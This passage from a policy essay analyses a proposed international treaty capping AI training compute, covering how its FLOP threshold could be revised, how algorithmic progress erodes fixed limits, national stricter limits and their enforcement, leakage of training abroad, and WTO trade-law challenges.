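A country other than the United States or China has little chance of lowering the threshold for everyone. It may recommend an amendment, which the Executive Council must consider but need not adopt. The council must also hold a review conference every three years, but the conference can't overrule the council. The draft is unclear about whether the head of the technical body may repeat an emergency cut after its thirty days end, but either council member could veto repeated cuts.

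Leaving the treaty to start a stricter one would be worse, because a government that did so would lose most of its AI industry. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

The United States and China have a much stronger tool. Before a run above 10²² FLOP can begin, inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing at the data centre. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not limit the grounds for doing so. Both governments must agree to lower the threshold formally, but if China blocked a cut to 10²³, American inspectors could impose it in practice by refusing every run above 10²³ in every member country, including China.

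China could fairly object that the United States was using inspections to get around the consensus rule. But it would have to take the complaint to the Executive Council, where the United States has a veto. China would more likely tell its own inspectors to refuse American runs, and both countries could end up with an effective limit of 10²² that neither wanted. No other party has inspectors who can refuse runs, so a third country can tighten the rules only at home.

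### How other drafts set and revise the number

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and finds thresholds for regulating training that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals set several thresholds. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

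The table adds the 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to the four later plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Those four are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre, and Miotti and colleagues.

| Draft | Training ban above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
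| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

Miotti's two proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, so even one author's view of the right starting point can change a lot. The two plans with the highest thresholds also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed, a run would take over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under such a treaty, a stricter country could lower both the speed cap and the limit on total compute.

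The drafts are vaguer about how to revise the numbers. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold and make a future agency responsible for adjusting it, but they give no voting rule for either. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's argument that thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect.

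An outdated threshold would do less damage under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The decision to pause would depend on evidence about the particular model, so the threshold would only have to be low enough to trigger audits of dangerous models.

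Miotti and Wasil's draft already contains a stricter-measures clause. It lets any state or group of states regulate AI systems below the treaty's thresholds and use criteria other than FLOP, such as performance on tests. It doesn't require countries that adopt stricter rules to notify anyone, and it doesn't help them enforce those rules.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Suppose developers need *g* times less compute each year to reach the same capability. To hold the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year. A threshold that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

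Scher and colleagues assume that *g* is 3, based on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues later arrived at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined the results of many tests into a single capability scale so that they could compare old and new models. To estimate how much compute alone adds to capability, they compared models within three of Meta's LLaMA families, because the models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

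This estimate is very uncertain. The three families taken separately give central values between 4 and 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study.

The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher rate for developers catching up with an existing model. A commenter replied that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. But catching up is the case that matters for a treaty, because the threshold is meant to keep a known capability out of reach.

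The table shows the threshold that would keep capability constant under several rates of progress. The 1.5-fold rate is a hypothetical case in which limits on research slow progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches 10²² FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
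| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |

The last column matters because the draft requires no reports or approvals below 10²² FLOP. At sixfold progress, a country that kept its national limit up to date would lower it past that threshold before the first review conference. By then, developers in every other member country could also train models as capable as those the treaty originally banned, without reporting them to the technical body. The plans by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues have the same hundredfold gap between their two thresholds, so the gap would close in the same time.

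The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. That limit is ten times the monitoring line, so an updated version of it would reach the line in half the time. This would take 2.1 years at threefold progress or 1.3 years at sixfold.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the margin lasts one year, so it has already gone.

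However, the treaty itself would slow this ageing. The draft bans research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and it limits runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Nobody knows how much these rules would lower *g*, and Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite them.

Progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change in model design, the move to the transformer architecture. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A research ban might prevent the next jump, but if it failed, the threshold could suddenly become badly outdated. Changing what research the treaty restricts also needs the council's approval, so a deadlock could block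 those changes.

A constant rate is also a simplification for other reasons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that efficiency gains differ with the scale of training, and Ho and colleagues warn that they may be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. If so, a threshold of 10²⁴ would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. These measures track what the best models can do, not how much compute they need, but the acceleration is still a reason not to rely on the slower rates.

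### Checking a limit below the common one

Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a country could enforce a stricter national limit fairly easily. Governments submit the reports on planned runs, so a country with a limit of 10²³ could refuse to submit one for any larger run, and starting an unreported run would break the treaty as well as national law. Inspectors would also examine the training code and data, so the government would not have to rely on the developer's own account.

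The treaty would do little to help a country enforce its own ban on runs below 10²² FLOP. The technical body would still monitor how owners use any cluster larger than 16 H100s, for example by measuring power use or rerunning reported work, but its task would be to look for activities that the treaty bans. An inspector who noticed a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would have no duty to tell the government that had prohibited it.

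Clusters too small for the treaty to monitor are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes a secret run above the common threshold impractical on that hardware. The same chips would reach 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in three weeks and 10²³ in ten. A country with a 10²³ limit would have to monitor any cluster of two or more H100s to make a breach take as long as a breach of the common threshold.

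Finding such small clusters is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A government searching its own territory also has sales records, electricity bills and the power to enter buildings, so it should do better than a foreign intelligence agency. For the smallest clusters, though, it would probably still have to rely on whistleblowers and heavy penalties.

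Developers could also get round a lower limit without hiding any chips. Ansari lists three methods: fine-tuning an existing model, splitting a training run across several jurisdictions, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A company in the strict country could buy access to a foreign model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and distil it into one that complied with the national limit. To prevent this, the country would have to count at least some of the compute used to train the larger model.

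A country that wanted to keep such foreign models off its market would need information from abroad. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but the draft gives other parties no right to that information.

### A model clause

A stricter-measures clause for this treaty could fill these gaps. It should come directly after Article IV, which contains the ban, to avoid the narrow reading that Washington State's clause received. The six provisions below are a suggestion, and no government has proposed them. The first is the right itself:

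> Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from setting lower limits than those in Article II on training runs, post-training runs or chip clusters within its jurisdiction. No authorisation or certificate under this Agreement obliges a Party to permit an activity that its own law prohibits.

The text lists three kinds of limit because lowering only one would leave gaps. If a country capped new runs but not post-training, its developers could keep improving older models. The second sentence covers the exceptions the technical body may grant and any later system in which countries accept each other's certificates.

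Unlike the Basel and Rotterdam clauses, this one doesn't require stricter measures to accord with international law. WTO rules would apply anyway, and repeating the condition would let opponents raise trade complaints inside the AI treaty too. Stricter limits should use the treaty's definition of FLOP so that the figures are comparable. Proposed definitions differ: Scher and colleagues count operations at 16-bit precision or in the format used, whichever total is higher, while Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations.

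> A Party that sets a lower limit notifies the Technical Body at least sixty days before the limit takes effect and gives its reasons. It may withhold information that would help others cause harm. In an emergency, it may notify within 48 hours after acting. The Technical Body keeps a public register of these limits. A fault in the notice or the reasons does not invalidate the limit.

Duties to consult or give reasons have rarely changed governments' decisions on wildlife trade or epidemics, so this provision requires little of governments. The register is its most useful part, because it would show developers which rules apply where and the council how many countries consider the common threshold too high. The exception is there because a government that feared a pathogen might be unable to explain its concern fully without helping someone make one. The provision's last sentence stops opponents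 from challenging a limit by disputing the science behind it.

Sixty days is a compromise. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls by about a sixth in that time. Developers might also rush to start large runs before the deadline, but the government could refuse to submit their reports in the meantime.

> At the request of a Party with a registered limit, the Technical Body uses its own staff to check training runs and chip use in that Party's territory down to that limit. It also tells the Party whether, as far as its records show, a model on sale there exceeded the limit in training. The Party pays the additional cost. No member of the Executive Council may veto this assistance.

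This provision adds the most to the freedom countries already have. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, since the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency lets a state ask for inspections of any of its nuclear activities. Scher and colleagues also point to the agency's Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. States choose whether to accept that protocol, so the agency already inspects some countries more closely than others.

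Without the ban on vetoes, a government that had blocked a lower common threshold could also stop the technical body from helping any country enforce its own. The stricter party pays because members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget and would resent paying to enforce a limit they had rejected. The body's own staff carry out the checks because American and Chinese inspectors would otherwise gain a veto over smaller runs as well.

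The technical body would answer only yes or no about foreign models, which protects the developer's secrets. It could not answer for a training run below 10²² FLOP unless the country where the run took place had also registered a lower limit.

> A Party may apply its limit to its nationals, and to companies they control, wherever they train models. The Technical Body informs that Party of any reported run abroad that appears to break its limit. Other Parties need not stop the run, but they may not forbid or punish compliance with the limit. A run that takes place in several countries counts as one run.

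The host country is unlikely to enforce a limit that it refused to adopt, so the provision only requires it not to interfere. That is still useful, because governments have obstructed foreign rules before. China forbade its airlines to comply with the EU's carbon market, and the US Congress authorised a similar ban.

In their article on research, Scher and colleagues raise the case of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The rule on runs in several countries deals with this case, but it would not stop a company from moving its headquarters and ownership abroad.

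> Two or more Parties may register a common lower limit and may reduce it further by a two-thirds vote among themselves. The Technical Body checks that they all comply. Any other Party may join on the same terms, and a member may leave with six months' notice.

Article VII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly preserves the right of any group of states to agree to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories entirely, as Latin American countries had done in 1967. A group of countries that adopted stricter rules would need outside checks even more than a single country would, because each member would want proof that the others were complying.

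Two-thirds voting would keep the group from repeating the main treaty's deadlock. Finke suggests a similar rule for loosening an agreement, under which a chosen subset of signatories could decide to move to the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely. Loosening the rules affects everyone, though, while this group could tighten them only for its own members. An outvoted member could leave and return to the common threshold.

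> When five Parties have registered lower limits, the Executive Council votes within ninety days on lowering the common threshold, and any member that objects publishes its reasons. If the Council lowers the threshold, any registered limit at or above the new threshold lapses. Parties with limits below the new threshold review them within six months and may keep them.

The draft does not otherwise oblige the council to vote on a reduction, so a member could block one by keeping it off the agenda, as a few governments did with refrigerant gases. Five is an arbitrary number, but it should be small enough for a group of middle-sized countries to reach. The review responds to a complaint from the shipping industry, which fears that regional carbon prices will stay in place after a global one is adopted. Countries could keep their lower limits because the parties might later fail to revise the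 new threshold too.

None of the six provisions would lower the threshold in a country that blocked the reduction, but a different default could. Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years, after which parties that still can't agree on the conditions for relaxing it may extend it for two more years or end it. Drafters could also set a default for reductions, with the threshold falling by two thirds each year unless the whole council agreed to stop the reductions, so that one member's veto would keep them going.

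The main difficulty would be getting the United States and China to sign, since each would give up in advance the power to block a reduction. The schedule would also lower the ban's threshold to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then break the ban in about a week, so the parties would have to monitor far smaller clusters in every member country.

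## Competition and fragmentation if some countries lower the threshold alone

If a country sets its own limit at 10²³ FLOP while the common threshold stays at 10²⁴, its developers may use only a tenth as much compute as their foreign rivals. How much the country loses depends on its place in the AI industry. New Zealand has no developers of leading models, while the United States has most of them. The EU has only a few, such as Mistral AI in France, but it has a huge market.

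| Country | Production rule: no training above 10²³ FLOP at home | Market-access rule: no sale of models trained above 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Loses little and changes little | Users lose stronger models; foreign developers hardly notice |
| United States | Leading developers train smaller models or move runs abroad | Developers lose their home market for larger models, wherever they train them |
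| EU | Loses data-centre business and holds back its few developers | Users lose stronger models; foreign developers must decide whether to build a smaller one |

New Zealand's training limit would at least close off one place where developers from stricter countries might move. Malaysia, which has many data centres but no leading developer, would lose more business by setting a limit, but would close off a more useful place for them to go. A market-access rule would hurt a small country more than a training limit and protect it only from misuse at home. A pathogen that someone abroad designed with a larger model could still spread across the border.

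Of these three, only the United States could hold back the best models directly by limiting training. The EU has more influence as a buyer than as a producer.

The losses would also take time to appear. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, many of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A country that limits only new training runs loses nothing until somebody trains a better model within the common threshold. But a market-access rule without an exemption for older models would immediately remove many of them from use.

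### How far a stricter leader would fall behind

The usual objection to a unilateral American limit is that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

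Most measurements of the gap are close to six months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026 a US government centre tested a leading Chinese model and put it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. More recent headlines point to different trends. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months.

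Other reports describe the gap as almost gone. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at around 3 per cent in October. These figures compare test scores, and a small difference in scores can represent months of work. On Epoch AI's scale, the best models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by 8 points in early 2026, which is only about 5 per cent of a leading model's score but put them four months behind.

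The gap also depends on the skill being tested. On British and American government tests of hacking ability in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). If hacking is the main worry, the United States has more time than the general scores suggest.

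In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that none of these estimates shows what would happen if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation from American models. If the derived part is large, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and a pause would gain more than six months.

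Under a deadlocked treaty, the common threshold would also stop Chinese developers at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a tenfold difference in compute equals about 1.3 years of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and 2.1 years if it falls threefold. If the United States set a national limit of 10²³ FLOP, its developers would end up about 8 to 18 months behind, even if they kept a seven-month lead in everything except compute.

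They would probably not keep the whole lead, since part of it comes from better access to chips. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an analysis cited by Anthropic in which the Chinese company Huawei supplies only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Better access to chips would matter little under a treaty that kept every training run small. But with both limits fixed, the stricter country would stay roughly the same distance behind, whereas in an open race it could keep falling further behind.

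### Where the training would go

The best-studied estimates of leakage come from carbon pricing. In 2014 the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 studies, mostly simulations, of climate policies that covered only some countries. Without charges on imports, leakage averaged 14 per cent, so for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the stricter countries avoided, emissions elsewhere rose by 14 tonnes. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues later examined the records of multinational companies and found no sign that the EU's carbon market had made them move emissions out of Europe.

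A limit on training would probably leak more, because a steelmaker that moves abroad has to build a new plant, whereas a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. If renting a chip costs two to three dollars an hour, a run at the common threshold would cost between 560,000 and 840,000 dollars. Less efficient use of the chips might double or triple that, but the cost would still be trivial for a large company.

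The carbon estimates are also for fairly low prices, which a factory owner can choose to pay, whereas a developer can't pay to exceed a training limit at home. The harm from leaked carbon grows with each tonne, but a single dangerous model trained abroad could do most of the damage the limit was meant to prevent.

Chinese developers have already shown that training can move abroad. They moved it to get around American controls on chip exports, since China does not limit the size of training runs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims in a policy paper that Chinese laboratories use American computing power through data centres in other countries. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, but The Wall Street Journal independently reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train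 a model on rented servers there.

Leakage can also happen without anybody moving. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) splits other countries' response to a cut in emissions into three effects: they free-ride on the improvement, they take over some of the restricted production, and their incomes change, which affects how much they will pay for a cleaner environment. For compute, the shift of production to rivals is probably the largest effect. Customers who want a stronger model than the strict country's developers can offer will buy it from a foreign company. Chips that those developers no longer need would also become available to others.

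Imitation can extend the effect of one country's stricter rules to other countries. The newsletter essay *America First* argues that slowing American models would probably also slow freely downloadable models from other countries, because their developers rely partly on American work. Economists have modelled a similar effect for carbon, where cleaner technology developed under strict rules can spread abroad and reduce emissions there.

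The treaty would limit leakage because nobody could legally move a run larger than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the technical body would have a record of every run above 10²² FLOP that moved.

### What AI companies have done about stricter rules

Companies have withheld AI products from strict markets, though usually not for long. Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones in 2024, citing EU competition law, and released them in the spring of 2025. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU and the United Kingdom less than three months later. Meta went further in April 2025, when its licence for the Llama 4 models denied companies based in the EU the right to use them directly, although people there could still use products other companies had built with them.

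All three cases involved rules on competition, privacy or AI in general. A developer that can comply with a rule through paperwork or a redesign has reason to do so and return. If a country banned models trained above 10²³ FLOP, the developer could return only with a model trained with less compute or after the law changed, so its absence would probably last longer.

There is no clear public example of a developer moving its training to escape an AI safety law. That is only weak evidence that companies would stay, because existing laws give them little reason to leave. The EU's duties apply to models sold there regardless of where they were trained, and neither the EU nor California forbids large training runs.

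### How a lone cut could weaken the negotiations

The best-known economic argument against going first comes from *Global environmental problems* (Hoel 1991), which models two countries that suffer from the same pollution. Each country benefits from the total reduction but pays only for its own, so a selfish government cuts pollution until a further cut would cost it more than it gains.

Suppose two countries cut pollution by a joint total of *Q* units. Each gains 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 and pays *q*²/2 for the *q* units it cuts itself. Two selfish countries would each cut 4 units, for a net benefit of 56 each. If one cuts 6 to set an example, less pollution remains, so the other cuts only 3. The total rises from 8 to 9, so the other country's smaller cut offsets half of the leader's additional effort.

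The damage to later talks can be worse. The follower's net benefit has risen to 63, while the leader's has fallen to 49.5, not counting any satisfaction from setting an example. Under the best equal agreement, each country would cut 4.8 units and have a net benefit of 57.6. Both would have accepted that before the leader moved, when each had 56. Now the follower does better without an agreement, and it will sign only if the leader takes on more of the burden. If the leader's cuts are expensive and the follower's are cheap, shifting the burden can leave total emissions higher than if the leader had been selfish.

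Brandt (2003) sums up this research in *Unilateral actions*, remarking that such leadership "is seldom rewarded". The follower's reasoning depends on believing that the leader will keep cutting whatever happens. In Hoel's model, the leader's greater concern is fixed, so it cannot threaten to stop.

How well the model fits compute depends on why governments want large training runs. If China trains large models partly because it fears American ones, a smaller American programme could make China more willing to slow down, the opposite of what Hoel assumes. A treaty would also prevent China from responding with runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The bargaining problem would remain, because an American government that had already lowered its threshold to 10²³ FLOP could no longer offer that cut in exchange for a Chinese one.

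A government can partly avoid this by making its cut conditional. It could lower its limit for two years and renew the lower limit only if others follow, or promise to lower it again once other countries have lowered theirs. The EU tried the second approach in climate policy, committing to reduce its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 and offering 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never judged their efforts comparable, and the target stayed at 20 per cent.

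### When going first sends a useful signal

Brandt drops Hoel's assumption that everybody already knows the costs and the dangers. In his model, one government learns privately that cuts are cheap, and its costs are similar to everyone else's. Announcing this wouldn't prove it, because every government would like the others to believe that cuts are cheap. The government can instead make a cut so large that no government with high costs would copy it. Others then revise their own estimates and may cut more.

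For compute, this kind of signal would have to come from a country whose losses from the limit would resemble those of the governments it hopes to persuade. If New Zealand kept a limit of 10²³ FLOP for years, China would learn nothing about how much a country with large developers loses under it. An American limit would be far more informative. But even a small country could show whether a government can find and monitor small clusters, which would help answer objections about the cost of enforcement.

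A government can also act alone to show others how much harm it expects. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) models a government that knows pollution would harm it badly and cuts its emissions before negotiations to prove it. If the signal works, other countries accept larger reductions and total emissions fall. This only happens when a country gains more than it loses by being seen as vulnerable. For AI, the signal might be useful to a government whose evidence about an AI model and pathogens is too dangerous to publish. It could accept a visible loss to show that it believes the evidence.

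Brandt also identifies what he calls the curse of the initial mover. The country that goes first is likely to be the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so on average it will be disappointed.

AI companies ran a partial test in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to admitting outside evaluators and called for democratic countries, and then the whole world, to coordinate on a slower pace. China called the companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The models suggest that one reason for the suspicion is that a proposal is weak evidence of good intentions when its sponsor gives up little. Amodei had promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. China would find it harder to dismiss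 a binding American limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Amodei is more optimistic about companies setting an example for one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and governments do not compete for staff in the same way.

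Regulated companies could be a stronger force for a common limit. A developer that must obey a strict limit at home has a reason to want the same limit for its rivals, as chemical companies did once they were developing substitutes for CFCs. But the developer can also restore equal competition by getting the limit repealed, and its own legislature is usually easier to lobby than a foreign government. If training runs had to be smaller, few AI developers would have a comparable substitute to sell.

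### Whether strict rules would spread through the market

Some strict rules spread without a treaty. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's emission standards for cars. Manufacturers wanted to sell in California, so they learned to build cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose similar standards elsewhere, and Congress and other states adopted some of California's rules.

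In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a related pattern, the Brussels effect, in which companies sometimes apply EU rules to their products worldwide even if no other government adopts them. She gives five conditions for this: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a willingness to set strict ones, a target of regulation that can't easily move away, and a product that is cheaper to make to a single standard.

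A production rule on compute fails the fourth condition because training runs can move, whereas a market-access rule meets it because European consumers will stay in Europe whatever the rule is. The fifth condition is harder to meet. Safety testing or documentation for a model is cheapest to do once and use everywhere, and in 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread in this way. But to comply with a size limit worldwide, a developer would have to stop selling its best model everywhere, including in countries that allow it.

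Developers can also separate their markets quite easily. They already sell models in several sizes and can block an online service by country. Training a smaller model for the EU with 10²³ FLOP would take a tenth of the compute used for a 10²⁴ FLOP model, so offering both would add only about 10 per cent to the training bill.

The EU's ban on cosmetics tested on animals shows that a rule about how companies make a product can spread. Since 2013 nobody may sell such cosmetics in the EU, and dozens of countries have passed similar laws. A shampoo works just as well without animal testing, so companies could drop the tests everywhere without losing customers. A lower compute limit would spread in the same way only if smaller models became nearly as good as larger ones, and by then they might also be nearly as dangerous.

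Governments may copy a strict law even when companies do not apply it worldwide, as New York and Illinois did with much of California's law. But a ban is harder for a government to copy than a reporting requirement.

### Different limits and different ways of counting

If several countries lower their limits separately, developers face different limits and perhaps different ways of counting compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²² FLOP to train a model on text, 4 × 10²² for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²² to generate artificial training data. If three countries each set a limit of 10²³ FLOP, the model would be legal in a country that counts only the text training. It would be banned in a country that uses California's method, which adds the reinforcement learning for a total of 1.2 × 10²³, and in one that uses the EU's method, which also adds the artificial data for a total of 1.5 ×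 10²³.

The extra compute for several small models costs little, but complying with the rules for each run is expensive. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every run above 10²² FLOP needs its own report, approval and inspection. A large company can employ people to handle this, but a small developer would more likely train one model that meets the strictest limit or stay out of the strict countries.

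Without a treaty, regulators would often not know which models exceed a limit. Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025, include no compute figures for leading closed models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI marks its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative, but considers its figures for several Chinese models that anyone can download reliable. A regulator that relied on such estimates would find it easiest to act against the most open developers, and because many of them are Chinese, China could complain of discrimination.

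### Whether a ban on larger models would survive a trade complaint

A dispute over a model that a foreign company offers online would probably fall under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Countries have opened only the sectors they listed when they joined, so the strict country's duties depend first on whether it listed computer services without restrictions on foreign online suppliers. If it did not, its duties are much lighter.

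The closest precedent is a dispute in which Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws prevented its companies from offering online betting to Americans. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had opened this sector and that a complete ban was in effect a quota of zero, which the GATS forbids. It also accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost in part because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to domestic companies that took remote bets on horse races.

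A strict country could argue that a limit of 10²³ FLOP is a quality standard, because foreign companies may still sell any number of models below it. If judges treated the limit as a quota of zero for larger models, the country could rely on the exceptions for health and public order. Its case would be strongest if it had already banned equally large training runs at home, because keeping foreign models out while its own developers trained equally large ones for export would look protectionist.

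The complaining country would argue, with evidence, that compute is a poor measure of danger. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 147 on the capability index. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, scored 145 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

It would also propose a milder alternative, which is to test each model for the dangerous skill itself. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking tests of Kimi K3, which show that governments can already do this for some skills. The strict country could reply that tests miss abilities that users discover later, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That reply is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the country also used tests and could show what they had missed.

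A government might instead claim that the ban protects its essential security. The GATS allows this in an "emergency in international relations", and a WTO panel decided in 2019 that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. A general worry about future models might not qualify. But winning the case may matter less than it used to, because since the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing.

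### Moving alone or waiting for others

The case for acting alone is strongest for countries with little to lose. A government without leading developers gives up almost nothing by limiting training, and it can test its inspections and keep developers from moving there to escape limits elsewhere. The leading country would give up far more, but its limit would also have a much larger effect, and it might not fall behind as fast as the estimates imply if its rivals depend on its models. A legislature could also lift a national limit that proved needlessly strict, but nobody could undo the release of a model that helped someone start an epidemic.

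Supporters of early action can also question how much a lost lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the fear of China to argue for less regulation. Their estimates aren't necessarily wrong, but this history is a reason to examine them carefully.

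One reason to wait for a common rule is that if the leading country holds back and a less careful one takes its place, the world may get the same dangerous model a little later, with weaker safeguards. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, considers even his milder plan too generous to a rival. A government that tightens alone also gives up a bargaining chip, and if its industry visibly suffers, opponents of stricter rules elsewhere can cite the damage as a warning. Waiting could therefore lead to a stricter common rule, provided the talks are making progress.

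Countries that lower the threshold as a group would avoid some of the problems of acting alone. Developers would have fewer places to go, and each government would get something in return for lowering its own threshold. The countries' combined market might also be large enough to justify a separate model. But a group takes time to form, and each member may wait for another to go first. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even without an agreement with China, which would protect the companies from competition with one another but not from their Chinese rivals.

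For a leading country, lowering the threshold conditionally is probably safer than lowering it unconditionally or waiting indefinitely. The country could adopt the lower threshold in law now, have it take effect when a named group of countries adopts the same one, and publish the inspection results it would accept as proof. It could then still use its cut to bargain, and others could see exactly what they would get for their own. A conditional cut would do nothing about a model that was already dangerous, so a government that believed it faced one would have to decide whether to act before the others were ready.
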